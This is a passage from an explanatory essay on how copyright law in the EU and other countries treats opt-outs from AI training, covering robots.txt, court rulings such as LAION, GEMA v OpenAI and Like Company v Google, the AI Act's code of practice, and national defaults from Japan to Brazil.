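The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, this time also relying on the German version of Article 4. It judged machine-readability by the technology available when LAION made the copy in 2021, and found that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably act on the agency's terms then. Lawenda reports that the court said that what counts as machine-readable is disputed and that any technology can meet the requirement. On this approach, an opt-out in ordinary language that did not count as machine-readable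 in 2021 might count in 2026. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September and is due to rule on 17 December 2026.

Whether a refusal in a terms page counts as an opt-out affects few websites, though one photo agency's terms can cover millions of pictures. Lawenda searched the terms pages of sites in the five countries and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites refuse there. In Germany, counting refusals that appear only in terms pages would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs.

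Developers can reasonably insist on a fixed format, because a crawler may visit sites in dozens of languages and a ban on "bots" could be aimed at mining, search engines or heavy traffic. Kneschke's side can reply that any LAION employee who read the agency's terms would have understood them.

### Refusing some crawlers but not others

DPG Media and other publishers sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, in the Amsterdam District Court. In October 2024 the court found that the publishers' robots.txt files, though machine-readable, did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome because the files excluded only certain AI crawlers. Five weeks later the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

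If other courts follow both rulings, the trail site's original file, which names only GPTBot, would reserve the rights to its reviews against OpenAI but leave every other developer free to train on them. Such files are common. Lawenda found that, among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, the share naming only one operator's crawlers ranged from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia.

The Amsterdam approach is open to question, because the test under Article 4(3) is whether the rightholder has reserved a use, and a file that names ten AI crawlers makes the unwanted use fairly obvious. A rightholder also can't name a crawler that nobody has launched yet. On the other hand, a publisher that names GPTBot might object to AI training in general or only to OpenAI. A purpose-based signal, such as AIPREF's or Kelley's token, would remove this doubt because it applies to everyone who trains AI models.

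### Generative training and memorised text

A reservation under Article 4 matters for AI training only if the article's exception covers training. Critics argue that the legislators of 2019 had in mind analysis that produces information about works, whereas generative models produce substitutes for them. Supporters point to the broad definition of text and data mining and to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4(3) and so implies that the exception applies to training. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, still thought the exception's exact scope needed further study.

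Training may not involve any copying that copyright law restricts. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training records statistical patterns and does not fix the author's expression. If that is right, a reservation cannot forbid training itself, but it would still apply earlier, when the developer copies a page into a training dataset.

The Munich Regional Court took a stricter view in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court accepted that assembling a training dataset could count as mining. But it held that a model that had memorised the lyrics contained copies of them, even if only as numerical parameters, and that the exception did not cover those copies. It reasoned that the exception allows copying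 for analysis, whereas keeping the lyrics in the model went further and harmed the songwriters' interests. The court held OpenAI responsible rather than the users who typed the prompts.

On this reasoning, a songwriter can object to memorised lyrics without having published a reservation. This is a practical difficulty for developers, who cannot know before training exactly which passages a model will memorise. The ruling came from a court of first instance, and other courts do not have to follow it.

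### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation binds national courts, is now considering its first case on generative AI. The plaintiff, Like Company, runs Hungarian news portals and alleges that Google trained Gemini on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Hungarian court referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges for important cases, heard the parties in March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, Google's law firm.

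On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion, which the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also reasoned that the special right for press publishers covers the "online use" of a press publication, and that training is not such a use. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally permits the training of language models. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on such hypothetical questions are provisional.

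Szpunar attached two conditions to training, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains. A developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. It must also respect reservations of rights. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to express them, and thinks that even a website's terms could suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Like the Hamburg appeal court, he makes a reservation's validity depend on what software can do.

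His test for chatbot answers gives more weight to barriers. When a chatbot retrieves an article, he would ask whether it got access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. He would also ask whether its answer only reports the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot could therefore tell a hiker that the ridge path ices over in November, but could not closely retell a newspaper's article about it. Ignoring robots.txt is harder to describe as getting around a barrier, so a refusal placed there may protect a publisher less against chatbot answers than against training.

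Szpunar also concluded that the exception for training passes the "three-step test", an international rule that an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel objects to the economics behind the opinion, counting 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. This objection is strong in Google's case, since French and British regulators both found that publishers depend on it, but weaker for AI companies without a dominant search engine.

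The judges have begun deliberating and have not set a date for the judgment. They often follow the Advocate General's opinion but don't have to. If they agree that the training questions are hypothetical, they may not rule on training, and developers and authors would have to wait for another case. The European Copyright Society had urged the Court to be cautious, partly because the facts the Hungarian court sent were unclear.

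### What the AI Act adds

An author who proves that a developer ignored a valid reservation can sue for copyright infringement. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". A public authority enforces this requirement.

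The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Act may also extend European reservations to training done outside the EU. Copyright is territorial, so American law normally governs copying on a server in Virginia, and fair use may allow it. A recital of the AI Act states that developers who sell a model in the EU should respect reservations wherever the training took place. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty by itself, so a developer could dispute that it has to comply.

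The duty is of limited use to the trail site's owner. The owner gets no compensation when the Commission fines a developer, and still has to bring a copyright claim to recover a loss. The duty may not cover a company that trains a small specialised model, although Article 4 of the copyright directive still applies to that company.

### The code of practice

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter refers to robots.txt by name. Signatories commit that any crawlers they run or commission will:

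- follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, along with later versions that the IETF shows to be workable;
- respect other machine-readable reservations if a standards body has adopted the protocol, or if it is technically up to date and rightholders use it widely;
- leave paywalls and other effective technical barriers intact;
- stay away from sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers.

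The code obliges its signatories to follow robots.txt, which RFC 9309 does not. Signatories also promise to reduce the risk of infringing outputs and to accept complaints from rightholders. The code encourages, but does not require, signatories with search engines to ensure that a site's refusal of AI training does not harm its place in search. Britain's competition regulator later made this compulsory for Google.

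The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that haven't signed are still bound by the AI Act, but have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

Lawenda points out that following the code does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. The code leaves other appropriate reservations in force, so a signatory could obey every robots.txt file and still infringe by ignoring a valid reservation made elsewhere. The crawling commitments cover only crawlers that a signatory runs or commissions. A developer that downloads an existing archive, such as Common Crawl's, is covered instead by the general duty in the AI Act.

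### The missing list and the plans for reform

The code's test for other protocols is vague, and the Commission tried to make it more concrete. From December 2025 to January 2026, it consulted on which protocols developers should recognise, aiming to publish a list. Lawenda found no such list by October 2026.

A short list of opt-out methods would cover most existing opt-outs. In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, more than 93% of the sites that opt out do so mainly through robots.txt rules for named crawlers or through Cloudflare's Content Signals. The TDM Reservation Protocol is the main method for at most 1.73%. But counting websites understates the needs of photographers and musicians, whose work circulates on sites where they don't control robots.txt.

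Developers have to support methods that hardly anyone uses if the Commission lists too many protocols, but they may treat unlisted ones as worthless if it lists too few, even though the code says otherwise. Waiting for international standards, as the Disruptive Competition Project advises, would leave European authors without certainty until AIPREF finishes its work. Kelley's token could qualify under the code even without the IETF's approval, if enough rightholders adopt it.

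The Commission has also begun to consider changing the law. During 2026 it called for evidence to assess possible copyright measures, and by October it was running a targeted consultation. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences of the same name, argues that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that developers do not respect existing tools. It proposes a standard, an EU registry of opt-outs, and a broader research exception that neither contracts nor technical barriers could override.

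Others want more far-reaching changes. Mondaq's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* describes a study for the Parliament that recommended clarifying or revising Article 4. Another proposal is a rebuttable presumption of use, under which a court would assume that a developer had trained on a work unless the developer proved otherwise. Italy has so far kept the existing scheme, and its law requires AI training to comply with the national versions of Articles 3 and 4 (Euroconsumers, 2026).

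### A photograph on two websites

Suppose the trail site's owner takes a photograph of the ridge path and publishes it on the site, using robots.txt to opt out of all AI training. A reader copies the photograph without permission to a hiking forum that has no opt-out. A developer then crawls the forum, but not the trail site, and trains an image model on the photograph.

The developer first has to show lawful access. Anyone can open the forum, and it is not the kind of obviously illegal source that Szpunar excluded. The owner could argue that access to an unlawful copy is never lawful. Accepting that argument would make the exception almost unusable for forums and social media, where a crawler cannot tell who had permission to post each picture.

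The owner has a better argument about the reservation. Article 4(3) refers to the use of *works*, and the photograph is the same work on both sites. The wording does not limit a refusal to one web address. The developer would answer that a reservation also has to be appropriate and machine-readable, and that its crawler cannot use a file on a site it had no reason to visit.

A developer would also cite the German image-search rulings, which protected search engines partly because they could not distinguish unauthorised copies from authorised ones. The owner could reply that thumbnails helped people find the original photograph, while an image model may produce a picture that replaces it.

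A mark embedded in the photograph would help the owner considerably, provided the forum's software did not strip it out, because the file the developer copied would then contain the refusal. An EU registry could help even without a mark, if developers could use image-matching software to check pictures against it. The duty to use "state-of-the-art technologies" would then give them a strong reason to consult it. Without a registry, it is hard to say what a developer should have checked.

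The case is different if the forum had a licence to publish the photograph. In *LAION*, the Hamburg appeal court treated the agency's reservation as the photographer's own because the agency was a licensee under a contract. It does not follow that a licensee's silence cancels a reservation the photographer has made elsewhere. A careful photographer would still require every licensee to publish the same reservation.

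None of the European rulings described here settles the case. The wording of Article 4(3) favours the owner, but current practice favours the developer, since crawlers read the robots.txt file of the site they visit and the code's robots.txt rule requires nothing more. Even if the owner is legally right, the photograph will probably end up in the training data.

### Who carries the burden

The most common criticism of the European scheme is that it puts the burden on authors, who must know that the exception exists, find an opt-out method that courts accept, and repeat the opt-out wherever their work appears. Most of the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt.

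Defenders of the opt-out usually reply that an opt-in rule would be worse, because developers would need a licence for every item. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a middle course between an opt-in rule and an unrestricted exception. Biga acknowledges that the law has to trade one side's gains against the other's, and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces. Meta, which refused to sign the code, funded the research. The argument about outputs has some force after the GEMA ruling, but it helps only authors whose expression reappears, so it would not protect the trail site from a chatbot that writes a competing guide in different words. Biga also accepts that an opt-out works only with clear criteria and standardised reservations, which the EU does not yet have.

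Authors who opt out also have trouble checking whether developers complied. Szpunar points to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. Under the Commission's template, however, large developers list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, so a small site with 400 reviews will rarely appear.

A reservation also does little about past training. If a developer lawfully copied the reviews in 2022, a refusal in 2026 doesn't make that copying unlawful, and Article 4 lets the developer keep the copies for as long as the mining needs them. A refusal gains some effect over time because developers train new models and collect new pages. It has the most effect for news and the least for old work that rarely changes. Creative Commons proposes a levy to fund the open information ecosystem, which could recognise the value of past contributions without anyone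 having to trace them. Individual authors would have no right to payment, so the author of a particular review might receive nothing.

The last difficulty is whether a refusal counts when someone other than the rightholder wrote it, as with those that Shoptet's template added to thousands of Czech shops. Article 4(3) requires an express reservation by the rightholder. A developer could argue that a merchant who never opened the settings page has reserved nothing, and Lawenda considers the question legally open. The Hamburg court's treatment of the photo agency gives some support for counting these refusals, since merchants also have a contract with their platform. But the agency had licensed rights in the photographs, while a platform may do no more than host a shop's pages.

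If courts discounted every default refusal, the result would be lopsided, because European law would still treat the absence of an opt-out as permission. Lawenda points out that sites on platforms that write no opt-out are open to AI crawlers without any decision by their owners.

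## Which default other countries have chosen

European law lets developers mine a page unless its owner refuses. Japan and Singapore allow training without the owner's permission, and usually even if the owner refuses. Australia requires the owner's permission. India's government has proposed replacing the right to refuse with payment to authors, and the United Kingdom has not decided.

A freelance illustrator in Melbourne might draw for magazines and children's publishers. Her pictures would appear on her clients' websites, Instagram, and a portfolio page run by a hosting company, and she couldn't edit the robots.txt file of any of these sites. Because copyright is territorial, the rule that applies to her drawings would depend mainly on where a developer copies them, not on where she lives.

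### Allowed, and a refusal mostly has no effect

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits any use of a work that isn't meant to let someone enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. For example, a program may extract statistical patterns from a million drawings because it doesn't enjoy them as a person looking at them would. The exception dates to 2009 (Ueno, *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*), and Japan's parliament broadened it in 2018. It covers commercial training. Unlike the European exception, it has no opt-out and does not require lawful access (Chambers, *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026).

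The exception does not apply to uses that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, gave the example of a newspaper that sells its articles as a database for computer analysis, or can be expected to, and uses technical measures to keep crawlers off its website. A developer that gets around those measures to collect the same articles for training may be infringing copyright. Refusing crawlers can therefore matter in Japan when it protects a product, but the illustrator has no database to sell.

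Another limit is more useful to her. Under the agency's guidance, reproduced by AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing, the exception does not cover training on a particular creator's works that is meant to generate that creator's own expression. A company would need her permission to adjust an image model on 300 of her drawings so that it could produce her characters, but not to train a general model on hundreds of millions of pictures that included the same drawings. Her case would be weaker if a company's model drew new characters in her style, because copyright does not protect style alone.

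Robots.txt has more effect on AI answers. Article 47-5 lets search services show small parts of works, and its regulations withdraw that permission if robots.txt forbids collecting the work. The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) uses this rule to argue that services that ignore robots.txt when grounding their answers run a higher risk of infringement. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on European law supports the opposite view. The association also reports that AI answers have cited its members' articles despite their robots.txt rules. One member, the Yomiuri Shimbun, sued Perplexity in August 2025.

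In Singapore, a website owner can prevent copying for AI training with a barrier such as a paywall, but not by refusing permission. Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021, in force since November 2021, allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using works as examples to improve a program. Section 187 voids any contract term that excludes this use, so the photo agency's terms in the German *LAION* case would not have stopped training in Singapore. But the developer must have lawful access to the work, which rules out getting around a paywall.

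Both laws leave it to authors to keep their work out of training, and developers need no signal from them to use it. The illustrator is no worse off than authors who run their own websites, because the refusals they put in robots.txt are mostly ineffective too. She could put her portfolio behind a paywall, but art directors who browse for illustrators would no longer see it, and the copies on her clients' sites would stay open.

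Defenders can point out that these rules avoid the problem of reprints, which FAI raises against opt-outs. A small company in Singapore need not investigate who posted each picture, because the exception can still apply if it copies from an infringing page without knowing that the page is infringing. The drawback is that authors are not paid and have no say in whether their work is copied.

### Permission required

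Australia has no general fair use defence. Its Copyright Act 1968 permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting, and none of them clearly covers commercial AI training. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, asked for views on adding a text and data mining exception, according to Simpsons' *Australian Government rules out text and data mining exception for AI training*. On 26 October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out.

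That decision left the law unchanged. The government asked an existing advisory group to work on licensing, and Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025) reports that the group is examining paid collective licences. Under such a licence, a developer pays one organisation, which shares the money among many authors. Australian schools already pay for much of their copying this way.

The Australian default suits the illustrator best in principle. The developer has to ask her first, she needs no signal, and it doesn't matter who controls the websites that show her work. But a developer might not be able to reach her, since a magazine's website may not credit her or link to her. A developer that didn't ask would be hard to catch, and a lawsuit over a few hundred drawings could cost her more than she would win. The advisory group is also looking at cheaper ways to enforce copyright. A collective licence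 would make it easier to get permission, but she would have to accept a standard price.

### Payment without a right to refuse

India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper on 8 December 2025 proposing a mandatory licence for AI developers. According to Mondaq's *Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training*, developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access. Copyright owners could not opt out, but they would receive a royalty fixed under the law and paid through a collective body designated by the government. Developers would pay only once they launched a system commercially, according to The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025).

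The committee behind the paper considered giving developers a free exception, which large technology companies wanted, and relying on voluntary licences, which creators wanted. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that the committee rejected both. A free exception pays authors nothing, and voluntary licensing requires the millions of separate negotiations that make an opt-in rule expensive.

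Developers would pay most of the cost. Crawlers would not need to read refusals, but the collecting body would need some way to find each work's author, such as a register. The illustrator could be paid for a drawing on a client's website even though she doesn't control the site, which no system based on robots.txt allows.

Her share might be very small. If a developer paid 1% of $1 billion in revenue and the body divided it equally among ten million authors, each would get one dollar. A formula based on use would be fairer but would require records of what each model learned from. The Indian proposal also gives her no way to stop an image generator from learning from characters she drew for small children, even if her objection isn't about money.

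In *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026), the law professor Arul George Scaria questions whether the payment belongs in copyright law at all. Scaria was still discussing the scheme as a working paper in May. The comparison with a tax fits a flat royalty in particular, because the developer would owe the same amount whether or not it used a particular artist's drawings. No one would have to pay until Parliament passed legislation.

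### Undecided

Since 2014, UK law has let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for non-commercial research, and contracts cannot override that right. Commercial training generally requires permission. In December 2024 the government proposed letting companies train on works unless rightsholders opted out, much as in the EU.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded 11,520 responses to its consultation on the proposal. Only about 3% of those who used the online form supported it. Creative workers expected the opt-out to be impractical, while some AI companies and researchers thought it too restrictive to attract developers who could train more freely elsewhere. Many respondents had copied or adapted template letters, so the number of responses is better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion.

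The House of Lords then delayed a data bill for months over the issue, and the final act required the government to publish a report. In that report, published on 18 March 2026, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred policy without choosing a replacement. It wanted more evidence and planned to watch litigation and licensing markets abroad. DLA Piper (2026) concluded that there was no longer a proposal for a training exception, and Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) found every option still open. British publishers got more from the competition regulator, which gave them controls over Google's AI features in June 2026.

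Britain has not decided whether to change its rule, so the existing one still applies, and an illustrator has roughly the same protection against commercial AI training there as in Australia. The developer is supposed to ask for permission, even if the illustrator has not used a technical signal to opt out.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text would let research bodies, libraries and similar institutions mine works for non-commercial purposes. In other cases, authors could forbid the use of their works in AI development, and developers would have to pay for the works they used, even if the authors had not objected. Developers would also have to disclose publicly which protected content they had used. But the text sets no format for refusing, which is the main difficulty for authors without a website,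 as it is in Europe.

| Country | If the author is silent | If the author refuses | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, in force | Training allowed, free of charge | Usually no effect on training | Author |
| Singapore, in force | Training allowed, free of charge | No effect, though a paywall can work | Author |
| Australia, in force | Permission needed | Permission still needed | Developer |
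| India, proposed | Training allowed for a royalty | No effect | Developer pays, collecting body finds authors |
| United Kingdom, in force but under review | Permission needed, except for non-commercial research | No effect on non-commercial research | Developer |
| Brazil, Senate bill | Training allowed for payment | Training forbidden, except for research and similar uses | Author to refuse, developer to pay |

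### What the rulings against Meta decided

In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. Under the main clause, quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), Meta could "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages associated with an account. A newspaper with a Facebook page would have agreed to let Meta do this to its own website. Meta said it needed accurate information about products in advertisements and was not planning to scrape news sites. A day after the first press report, it removed the word "train" from the terms, but legal experts still considered them very broad.

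The Oslo District Court suspended Meta's terms on 28 October at the request of Norwegian media companies, including the broadcasters NRK and TV 2. According to Skipperø's *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (2026), the court thought the companies could lose control of their content, and its order lasts until a final decision on whether the terms are lawful. The publishers' association says the court agreed that Meta was dominant and that the terms were unreasonable. The case concerned a powerful company's contract, and the court did not decide whether AI training is allowed in Norway when a publisher has not objected. Norway is outside the EU and was not bound by the 2021 deadline for adopting the EU's text and data mining exceptions.

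A São Paulo judge, Guilherme Madeira Dezem, went further on 3 November by suspending the clause for members of three Brazilian media associations and barring Meta from punishing those that refused it. Writing for one of the associations, Gama (2026) reports in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* that the judge also prohibited unauthorised collection of the members' content, including for AI training, because he saw signs of copyright infringement as well as contractual abuse. The fine for disobeying is one million reais a day, up to 100 million.

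That order bears on the default because the judge treated permission as necessary, but it is weak support for a general Brazilian rule. *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he ruled before Meta had responded, and the order protects only the associations' members, so it does not cover a freelance illustrator. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta paused the terms indefinitely on 5 November.

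The dispute exposed a weakness in rules that require permission. Meta could have obtained permission from millions of businesses at once by threatening to close their accounts. Ordinary users are already in a similar position, because Meta can train on their public posts. When the illustrator puts a drawing on Instagram to attract clients, the platform's terms may give Meta the consent that Australian law would otherwise require it to ask for. A permission rule therefore needs some limit on the terms a dominant platform can impose. In Norway that limit came from a court considering market power, and in Brazil it came partly from contract law.

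### A crawler in one country, a model in another

Training rules are much less effective if a developer can choose where to train. Suppose a company's crawler in Singapore copies one of the illustrator's drawings from a magazine's public website. The company trains an image model in Japan and sells access to it in Sydney, London and Munich. The copying was probably lawful in both Singapore and Japan, and Australia's decision to require permission doesn't change that.

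The Australian, British and German courts can still act if the model itself contains a copy of her drawing. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tested this in a London lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing pirated goods. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs. She later let Getty appeal.

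A week after that judgment, the Munich court in the GEMA case held that a model did contain the song lyrics it had memorised. If the Munich view prevails, a developer has to consider copyright law in every country where it distributes such a model, whereas under the London view it can avoid most copyright problems by training in a permissive country. In either case, the illustrator can object under Australian law if the service gives a user in Sydney a picture that closely copies hers, but not if the picture merely competes with hers.

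The British government expects most training to happen in the countries with the most permissive laws. That weakens the case for a free exception in Britain, since copyright is only one factor in where companies build data centres, and the government was unsure whether reform would attract much investment. It equally weakens the case for strict rules, because a ban on training may produce no licence fees if companies train elsewhere. Some respondents to the consultation wanted British copyright law to apply to models trained overseas, but the government did not propose this.

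### A protocol, a treaty or conditions for selling

A common protocol is the easiest of the three remedies to extend across borders. Crawlers everywhere can read the same robots.txt group, and the four companies that promised to support Kelley's token could honour it even when they train in Japan. But the token's legal effect would vary by country. It could reserve rights in Germany, would usually add nothing in Singapore, and would be unnecessary in Australia. It would also help the illustrator only if the websites that show her work use it, so embedded marks or a registry would suit her better.

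A treaty could in principle give authors the same rights everywhere. The existing copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, lets countries create exceptions within limits and forbids them to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. Some critics of opt-outs argue that requiring authors to publish a machine-readable refusal is such a formality. Defenders answer that the opt-out only limits an exception, and that authors who don't use it still keep their copyright. Governments that can't agree on what the present treaty allows are unlikely to agree soon on a new one. The Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce books for blind people, took seven years to enter into force after it was first proposed in 2009, and it dealt with a much smaller conflict of interests.

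Rules on market access depend on where a company sells its model, so moving the servers does not avoid them. Under a recital in the EU's AI Act, developers who sell models in the EU are expected to respect European reservations wherever they trained. A developer can't remove the illustrator's drawing from a finished model only for customers in Munich, so it has to leave the drawing out for everyone, build a second model, or stay out of the European market. A large market's rules can therefore protect an author in Melbourne even if the training happens in Osaka.

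Smaller countries have less leverage. Meta removed news in Canada rather than pay for it, and an AI company might withhold its newest model from Australia if selling it there required permission for every work used in training. Developers would also have to satisfy several countries, and the strictest large market would in effect set the rule for everyone else. Regulators would need records of training data to check compliance, and a company that trained its models abroad might be slow to provide them.

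Even so, market access is the most promising route for countries that want their choice to affect models trained abroad. If the law depends on refusals, this route works best with a common protocol, because developers can't be expected to read a different format for every country. A royalty like India's needs no refusal signal and could apply to every model sold commercially in the country, provided the legislation covered foreign training. The illustrator might then receive a small payment from India for a drawing a company had copied in Singapore, but she would still be unable to keep the drawing out of the model.
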